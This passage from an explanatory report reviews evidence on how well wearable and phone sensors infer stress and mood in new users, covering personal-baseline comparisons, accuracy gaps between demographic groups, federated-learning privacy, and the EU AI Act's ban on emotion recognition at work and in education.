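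This link also varied between students, with a standard deviation of 1.29 around the average of 0.49. If the link is normally distributed across students, as the statistical model assumes, the score falls as reported stress rises in about 35% of them. Time of day explained far more of the score than students' feelings did. The model's fixed effects accounted for 13% of the variation with time of day included and 0.1% without it. Siepe and colleagues tried 15 ways of matching the readings to the surveys in time, and the link stayed weak in all of them.

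Notebookcheck notes that the study tested only one watch, the Vivosmart 4 from about 2018, which Garmin has since replaced. The results may not apply to newer models. However, *Assessing Stress Level Scores Against Wearables-Driven Physiological Measurements* (2025) also found that Garmin's score was only marginally useful for predicting reported stress. Heart rate, one of the inputs to the score, had the strongest link to reported stress.

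### The same phone app in eight countries

Meegahapola, Droz and colleagues (2022), in *Generalization and Personalization of Mobile Sensing-Based Mood Inference Models*, gave the same app to 678 students in China, Denmark, India, Italy, Mexico, Mongolia, Paraguay and the United Kingdom. Over four weeks in autumn 2020, the app asked them about 20 times a day what they were doing and how pleasant they felt, and collected about 329,000 mood reports. The researchers computed 105 features, including app use, movement and nearby Wi-Fi networks, from the ten minutes around each report, and trained random forests to distinguish positive from negative mood.

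The table gives AUROCs, where guessing gives 0.5.

| Other people in the training data | None of the test student's own reports | Half of the test student's reports |
|---|---|---|
| Students in the same country | 0.41–0.62 | 0.78–0.98 |
| Students in one other country | 0.46–0.55 | 0.66–0.73 |
| Students in all eight countries | 0.52 | 0.83 |

For new students, the models performed close to chance even within the country they were trained on, so moving to another country did not lower performance. Training on seven countries and testing on the eighth gave AUROCs of 0.41 to 0.56. Adding half of a student's own reports to the training data raised the average AUROC within a country from 0.51 to 0.85. The gain was much smaller when the other training data came from abroad.

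Meegahapola and colleagues suggest that the same behaviour can have different meanings in different places. For example, cycling is everyday transport in Aalborg but may be only exercise in Ulaanbaatar. It was a sign of good mood among the Danish students. In the United Kingdom, students were alone for 87% of their negative reports and 68% of their positive ones. In China and Denmark, students were more often alone when in a good mood than in a bad one. A model that learns from British students that being alone suggests a bad mood would be wrong more often in those two countries.

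European models transferred somewhat better within Europe. After personalisation, the model trained in Italy reached 0.78 in the United Kingdom and 0.76 in Denmark, but at most 0.70 elsewhere. Some samples were very small, with 20 students in Mexico and 24 in Denmark, so each test there included only four or five people. The study also took place during the pandemic, when students moved around less than usual.

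### How much a person's usual answer explains

The partly personalised models of Meegahapola and colleagues may have reached 0.85 with little ability to follow changes in mood. The study trained them on a randomly chosen half of each student's reports, so for most test reports there was a 75% chance that the report just before or just after was in the training set. Reports came 30 to 60 minutes apart, and a student's mood probably changed little in that time.

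The model could also learn each student's usual mood. Wi-Fi features were among the five most important in every country, and a student's home network can reveal who the student is. Suppose half of the students are positive in 95% of their reports and the other half in 60%. A model that only recognises which half a student belongs to would have an AUROC of 0.75, even though it can't tell any student's good hours from their bad ones. Learning usual moods can't be the whole explanation, since the country of the other students would then matter little.

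A fair test therefore compares a personalised model with a program that always predicts the person's own average. The share of the variation in ratings that this program explains is

R² = B / (B + W),

where B is the variance of people's averages and W is the variance of one person's ratings around their average. If averages differ by a standard deviation of 2 points and a person's ratings vary by 1 point, R² is 4 / (4 + 1) = 80%. DeMasi, Kording and Recht (2017), in *Meaningless comparisons lead to false optimism in medical machine learning*, found that a person's baseline can explain over 80% of the variance in some mood measures. About 77% of the literature they examined made comparisons that ignored it.

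*Comparing personalized and population-based models for predicting momentary negative affect* (Hammelrath, Rane and colleagues, 2026) included this baseline in a preregistered study. It analysed data from 242 outpatients in Berlin with conditions such as depression, anxiety and obsessive-compulsive disorder. For 14 days, the patients wore a smartwatch, shared their phone's location and rated their negative feelings up to eight times a day on a scale of 1 to 7. The models used heart rate, steps, activity, location, weather and time of day. The table gives the average error in points on the rating scale. For the known patients, the models trained on the first 80% of each person's ratings and predicted the rest.

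| Prediction | 218 known patients | 24 new patients |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all patients | 0.943 | 0.874 |
| Best shared model, sensors and context only | 0.932 | 0.866 |
| Shared random forest with age, medication, phone type and similar traits | 0.846 | 0.931 |
| Random forest with a personal offset | 0.596 | 0.857 |
| Neural network with personal parameters | 0.609 | 0.693 |
| The patient's own average | 0.600 | 0.682 |

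For the known patients, the best personalised model beat the best shared one by a wide margin but beat the patient's own average by only 0.004 points. The average explained 51.2% of the variation and the model 52.0%, so the sensors accounted for less than 2% of the variation the average left unexplained. A system meant to offer help at the right moment has to predict that remaining variation, because a constant prediction can't show when someone starts to feel worse.

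As the row with personal traits shows, adding age, medication and phone type reduced the error for known patients, probably because the combination identified each patient and let the forest predict their usual ratings. For new patients, adding the same traits made the predictions worse than using the average rating of all patients.

In the office study's worst-classified group, the most common answer was light stress, at 45%. Always giving that answer would score about 0.28 there, compared with 0.11 for always answering "no stress". Based on these group figures, a program that gave each person's most common answer would score roughly 0.42 over all 568 people, almost the same as the random forest's 0.43. Wearable signals from a new person were therefore about as useful for prediction as knowing that person's usual answer. The forest can still be useful, because it had none of the test person's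 labels.

Better sensing might still improve on the results of Hammelrath and colleagues. Their watch recorded heart rate for 30 seconds every ten minutes and did not measure skin conductance, and they averaged everything over two hours. They also excluded 161 of the 403 patients who provided data, mostly because they completed too few surveys, so the results are weak evidence about users who often ignore prompts.

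### From the first day to the ninth month

Sensors help very little on a new user's first day. In the table above, the best shared model using sensors and context reduced the error for new patients by 1%, from 0.874 to 0.866. The "new patients" figures in the last two rows depend on the first 80% of each patient's ratings, so they apply to a user after about 11 days.

A short questionnaire may slightly improve predictions for a new user. *Measuring affective state* (Berkemeier, Kamphuis and colleagues) describes an earlier study of 597 people in which a model predicted daily stress ratings from wearable and phone data. For people not in the training data, the correlation between predicted and actual ratings was 0.19, and it rose to 0.25 when the model also used an anxiety questionnaire.

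Once users start answering prompts, their own average becomes useful quickly. In the Berlin data, one patient's ratings had a typical error of 0.80 points around their own average and 1.15 around everyone's average, measured as root-mean-square error. If ratings are independent and the average stays stable, a prediction based on n ratings has an error of

0.80 × √(1 + 1/n).

With one rating from a user, the error is 1.13, hardly better than using everyone's average. It falls to 0.85 with eight ratings and to 0.81 with about 40, which a diligent user might provide in a week. Real users would need somewhat longer to reach these errors because ratings from the same day resemble one another. Most of the early benefit of personalisation can still come from a week of ratings, without any sensor data.

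Collecting data for more weeks doesn't guarantee that sensors will improve predictions. In *Mobile Phone-Based Unobtrusive Ecological Momentary Assessment of Day-to-Day Mood*, an early phone study, personalised models trained on 42 days of data predicted between 55% and 76% of ratings correctly, which was significantly worse than simple benchmark predictions.

Berkemeier and colleagues followed 16 PhD candidates in the Netherlands for about nine months. They wore an Oura ring, which records sleep, heart rate and activity, and an app recorded their phone use and location. Each evening, they rated from 0 to 100 how pleasant (valence) and how mentally active (arousal) their day had been. Predictions from random forests trained on a person's own days had an average rank correlation with the actual ratings of 0.30 for valence and 0.36 for arousal. Models trained on the other 15 people reached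 0.17 and 0.28.

This advantage can't come from learning a person's usual answer, because the researchers subtracted each person's average from the ratings and measured the correlation within each person. This result is some of the best evidence that sensors can follow changes within a person when there are months of labels. But a rank correlation of 0.30 is weak, and individual results for valence ranged from 0.14 to 0.60. Several participants also said they had sometimes based their arousal rating on how physically active they had been, which the ring measures directly.

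The test may still favour the personal models. Berkemeier and colleagues assigned days to training and test sets at random, so a model could learn from the days on either side of a test day. They also kept the set of features with the highest correlation for each person. Training on the first six months and testing on the last three would be closer to real use.

Group models can outperform personal ones if they also receive the user's recent answers. Gala, Sprigler and colleagues, in *From Detection to Forecasting*, studied 121 Dartmouth students who had each completed at least 160 weekly reports of anxiety and depression. The models predicted which of four severity levels a student would report the next week. A group model was 77.7% accurate on students it had not trained on, compared with 74.4% for the best model trained on one student's data alone. Further training on the student's own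 data did not improve the group models. Their input already included the student's last four scores, which indicated roughly what the student usually reported.

A stress study by Rozet and colleagues had a similar result. According to *Applying AI in the Context of the Association Between Device-Based Assessment*, individual models did better at first, but the group model overtook them as more data came in.

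There is still little evidence covering months of use. Nugroho, Rahmaniar and Ma’arif (2026) found 23 studies that used AI to detect long-lasting stress for *A Narrative Review of AI Frameworks for Chronic Stress Detection*, and only eight of them used wearable or everyday monitoring. They say that a lack of large, standardised, long-term datasets limits deep learning. Pretrained networks might need fewer labels from each user, but the results for UME, the skin-conductance model, come from existing datasets and don't show how it would perform for a new wearer over several months.

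Even with years of reports, high accuracy may mean only that a person rarely changes. In the Dartmouth data, the best personal model was less accurate for students whose scores varied more (correlation −0.89). The most accurate group model did best in weeks when students reported normal levels, and found only 32% of the weeks in which they reported severe symptoms.

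## Uneven errors, personal data and the law

The harm from an error, such as the Dartmouth model's failure to detect weeks of severe symptoms, depends on who acts on the output and whether the person it describes can correct it.

### Errors in health care, in cars and at work

In health monitoring, a missed state can mean that nobody offers help, while a false alarm worries the patient and takes up a clinician's time. Adler, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Detection*, compare smartphone models that classify people as depressed or not. One had an AUROC of 0.81 on undergraduates at a single location, while another was barely better than guessing, at 0.55, on a larger sample from across the United States.

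Adler and colleagues suspect that patients differ too much in their symptoms and in how they report them. They cite a study of 3,703 people with major depression that found more than 1,030 combinations of symptoms, the most common shared by only 1.8% of the group. If one patient sleeps through the day and another hardly sleeps, no single pattern of phone use identifies both. They offer these studies as examples and say only a systematic review could settle the matter.

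If a drowsiness detector in a car misses an episode, the driver can crash, and frequent false alarms give the driver a reason to switch it off. Some drivers will get more errors than others. A camera-based detector may misclassify naturally hooded eyes as a sign of drowsiness, and one that relies on heart signals may fail on drivers who take beta-blockers.

A patient or driver usually wants the system to be right, but workers and students may have no say in its use, and their employer or school may use the output to judge them. A call-centre worker whom the software labels irritable could lose a promotion and have no way to prove the label wrong, because no outside measure of feeling exists. If the software misreads someone because of their natural pitch, it repeats the error on every call, so collecting more calls doesn't average the error out and only makes the wrong label look more certain.

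### How an average hides a minority

Suppose a call centre has 1,000 workers, and 100 of them speak with an intonation that was rare in the training data. The software classifies 90% of the majority's calls correctly and 50% of the minority's, so its overall accuracy is

0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 50% = 86%.

An update then raises accuracy to 92% for the majority and lowers it to 40% for the minority. Overall accuracy rises to 86.8%, so the supplier can truthfully announce an improvement, although results for 100 workers are now less accurate than a coin toss.

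Small tests can miss such a group. If one person in ten belongs to it, a random sample of 15 people, the size of WESAD, includes no one from the group 21% of the time. Larger tests may still measure the accuracy gap imprecisely. Suppose accuracy varies between people with a standard deviation of 15 points, and a test includes 90 people from the majority and ten from the minority. The standard error of the gap is √(15²/90 + 15²/10) = 5 points, so the test could easily miss a real gap of five points.

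### Why a fair detector can give mostly false alarms

When a state is rare, most of a detector's alarms can be false, as with the earlier stress detector, even if its error rates are the same for everyone. Suppose a drowsiness detector catches 90% of drowsy minutes and wrongly flags 5% of alert ones, whoever is driving. A daytime driver drives for 500 minutes and is drowsy for five. On average, the detector catches 4.5 of the drowsy minutes and flags about 25 alert ones, so only about 15% of its alarms are correct. The false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to 0.9% for half of the alarms to be correct.

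A night driver who is drowsy for 50 of 500 minutes gets 45 correct alarms and 22.5 false ones, so 67% of the alarms are correct. The night driver has good reason to trust the alarm, while the other driver learns to ignore it, even though the error rates are the same for both. A separate cutoff for each group could make the alarms equally trustworthy, but the error rates would then differ. Designers have to choose which kind of equality matters more for a given use.

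### Measured gaps between groups

Optical sensors may be less accurate on darker skin because melanin absorbs some of their light. Pulse oximeters, which use light to estimate blood oxygen, have a well-documented accuracy gap. Among hospital readings that appeared acceptable, Sjoding and colleagues (2020) found that blood tests showed dangerously low oxygen in 11.7% of those from Black patients and 3.6% of those from white patients. Heart rate readings may be less affected. In a 2020 test of wearables on 53 people, Bent and colleagues found no significant difference in heart rate accuracy between skin tones, while movement made errors clearly larger. Neither study tested stress detection, which also depends on finer features such as the time between beats.

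*FairTune* (2025) reports that scaling up pretrained PPG models consistently widened the gaps between demographic groups when the models were adapted to estimate heart rate on different consumer and clinical devices. Fine-tuning that counterbalances the groups narrowed the gaps without lowering overall performance. In its simplest form, counterbalancing gives each window from a group with 10% of the training windows a weight of 10 and each of the other windows a weight of 1.11, so that both sets count equally in the loss. In some tests, the estimated gaps varied widely between training runs, so a single run is weak evidence that a model is fair.

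Differences in health matter too. HHISS, trained on healthy volunteers, did worse on people with opioid use disorder than on other healthy people.

Most of the evidence on faces and voices concerns gaps by sex and ethnicity. According to *Gender Fairness of Machine Learning Algorithms for Pain Detection* (2025), facial expression systems often do worse on under-represented groups, and researchers have found gender and ethnicity gaps in the detection of individual facial movements. *Fairness-Aware Few-Shot Learning for Audio-Visual Stress Detection* (2025) reports that gender bias persists in the best stress models that use sound and video. It attributes the bias to unbalanced datasets, missing demographic information and training that optimises only accuracy.

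Adapting a model to a few labels can add to the problem. The same paper argues that many "fair" versions of meta-learning constrain only the update of the shared weights (step 4 of MAML). They leave the first adaptation to a person's labels (step 2) unconstrained, and bias can enter there when datasets are small and unbalanced.

There is less evidence on age, disability and culture. FEEL's age and gender transfers don't help, because the models hardly worked for anyone. Amin and colleagues tested four devices on the same students, who varied little in age or ethnicity. *Retrieval-Augmented Personalization with Foundation Models for Wearable Stress Detection* describes a model that uses no age, gender or ethnicity data, to limit bias. But body signals already contain some of this information, since HRV falls with age and pitch differs between men and women. A model can therefore treat groups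 differently even without these attributes as inputs, and researchers who lack that data can't measure the difference.

### What personalisation reveals

Personalisation can reduce some of these errors, but it requires weeks of data on a person's body, whereabouts and feelings. Records like those the Berlin patients provided show when someone sleeps, when they leave home and which days are hardest for them.

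Removing the name does not make such a record anonymous. If software could sort people into four equally common levels on each of ten independent traits, such as resting heart rate or the strength of a brain rhythm, there would be 4¹⁰, or about a million, combinations, and only a few people in a large city would share each one. Real traits are correlated and change over time, so identification would need more of them, but a heartbeat or EEG recording contains many. People can't replace these traits after a leak as they can a password.

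Two designs reduce how much data leaves the device. With on-device training, the phone or watch adapts the model itself and uploads nothing. With federated learning, many devices train a shared model together:

1. A server sends the current weights to the devices.
2. Each device k trains on its own n_k windows and arrives at new weights w_k.
3. The devices send back their weights, or the changes to them, but not their recordings.
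4. The server averages them as w = Σ_k (n_k / n) · w_k, where n is the total number of windows, and starts again.

Averaging causes problems when people differ. If Anna and Ben had equal amounts of data, their opposite weights for gamma power would cancel out. The multi-task design described earlier avoids this if the devices share only the hidden layers and each keeps its own output layer, which also keeps the most personal part of the model private.

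The updates can still reveal the data used to compute them. In logistic regression trained on one window x with label y and predicted probability p, the gradient is (p − y) · x for the weights and p − y for the offset. Dividing the first by the second gives x exactly. If x = (2.0, 1.5), p = 0.3 and the user answered "stressed" (y = 1), the device sends (−1.4, −1.05) and −0.7. The server can recover both readings, and the negative offset gradient shows that the user answered "stressed". Combining many windows into one update makes this harder, but researchers have reconstructed training images from neural-network updates on small batches.

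Secure aggregation hides each device's model update. One device adds a random number to its update and another subtracts the same number, so the server learns only the total. Differential privacy limits how much each person can change the model and adds random noise. This also protects against someone who studies the finished model, but the noise reduces accuracy, especially when there are few users. Neither technique protects the prediction itself, so keeping heartbeat data on the watch does little for a worker whose employer receives the stress score.

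### The EU's ban at work and in education

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, bans AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The reasons given in *Recital 44*, in the Act's explanatory preamble, include the "limited reliability, the lack of specificity and the limited generalisability" of such systems, and the imbalance of power at work and in education. Poor performance on new people is therefore part of the legal justification for the ban.

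The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) explain how the Commission interprets the ban. They are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the ban means. The ban covers inferring emotion from biometric data, which the guidelines interpret to include faces, voices, typing rhythm, heartbeats, ECG and EEG. It does not cover inferring emotion from written text or detecting physical states such as pain or fatigue, so it does not apply to a system that warns professional drivers of fatigue. The guidelines count cars and other places of work as workplaces, so the ban would cover a system that inferred a lorry driver's anger unless the safety exception applied.

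The Commission's examples show where it draws the line:

| Allowed under the ban | Prohibited |
|---|---|
| A call centre tracks customers' anger | A call centre tracks its employees' anger |
| A learner chooses a language app that infers emotion | A school requires students to use that app |
| Exam software tracks where students look | The same software also infers their anxiety |
| Emotion recognition helps an autistic employee | An employer uses it to detect burnout or depression |

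The ban also covers recruitment and probation. The European Commission reads the medical and safety exceptions narrowly. Medical use means therapeutic use of devices with the CE mark, the sign that a product meets EU requirements. General monitoring of stress at work does not qualify. Safety means protecting life and health, not preventing theft or fraud. An employer could measure stress in someone who handles dangerous machines or chemicals if stress created a specific danger, but could not reuse the data to assess performance.

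The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* notes that neither the Act nor the guidelines distinguish mood from emotion, and that it is unclear whether the ban covers a meeting-transcription tool that infers emotion as a side function. The definition of biometric data is also disputed. EU data protection law counts data as biometric only if they allow or confirm a person's unique identification, but the guidelines drop this condition for the ban. If the stricter definition applied, many emotion recognition systems would fall outside the ban.

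Data protection law alone can restrict these systems. In 2022, Hungary's data protection authority ordered Budapest Bank to stop analysing emotions in recorded voices. It treated the voice data as ordinary personal data, and stressed that employees are vulnerable because they are subordinate to the bank.

### High-risk duties and the new dates

Emotion recognition outside work and education is legal but counts as high-risk. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, document the system, keep logs, allow human oversight, and achieve suitable accuracy and security. Their data must be sufficiently representative of the people the system will be used on, and they must check it for bias. A leave-one-subject-out score on 15 students would be poor evidence that a product sold to the public meets these data requirements.

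The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed these duties but left the ban on emotion recognition in place.

| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Ban at work and in education | 2 February 2025 |
| Duty to tell people that an emotion recognition system is being used on them | 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk duties for emotion recognition systems | 2 December 2027 |
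| High-risk duties for AI in regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

The law firm COBALT notes in *Digital Omnibus on AI* that the transparency duties kept their original date. Systems already on the market when the high-risk duties begin are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The amendment also lets more providers and users of AI process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. This makes it easier to measure gaps that would stay hidden in a model without demographic data.

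Similar rules may follow elsewhere. A Californian bill, AB 1883, would stop employers from using AI to infer workers' emotional states (Rosanes, 2026, *California targets AI emotion recognition in the workplace*). *California moves to bar AI emotion-reading tools at work* (Santiago, 2026) describes a statewide ban that would also cover the collection of neural data.

### The case for and against

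The case for these systems is strongest where they help the person they monitor. The Commission's guidelines mention treatment, diagnosis and help for people with autism, and fatigue warnings can prevent accidents. Fatigue is also easier to check than emotion, because it shows up in reaction times and steering.

EPIC, an American privacy organisation, argues in comments to the Dutch data protection authority that inferring emotion from outward signs is probably impossible. People hide anger to avoid conflict, and expression varies with culture and neurology. Psychologists dispute how much can be learned from faces, but even those who find shared patterns have not shown that a model can reliably infer one person's feelings. Marda and Jakubowska, of the rights groups ARTICLE 19 and EDRi, object to the uses of emotion recognition as well as the science. They point to systems said to identify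 good employees, good students or people likely to be violent, and to an EU-funded project that tried to detect lies from travellers' faces at the border.

*In the name of security (against science)* (Caso, 2025) argues that the EU's ban is too narrow because the recital's doubts about the science apply to every use. The objection is serious, since a border guard also has power over a traveller, and a model that fails on new people is as likely to fail at a border as in an office. The medical and safety exceptions likewise depend on a system's purpose, not its accuracy, so other rules have to keep out devices that work badly on new patients.

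Adler and colleagues propose a medical use that depends less on generalisation. After studies with 41 mental health clinicians, they suggest using sensor data alongside a patient's own reports, for example to see whether changes in that patient's sleep and symptoms occur together. The clinician compares the patient's current data with their past data and can ask the patient what happened. This matters because the clinicians found that sensor data needs context before it is useful in care.
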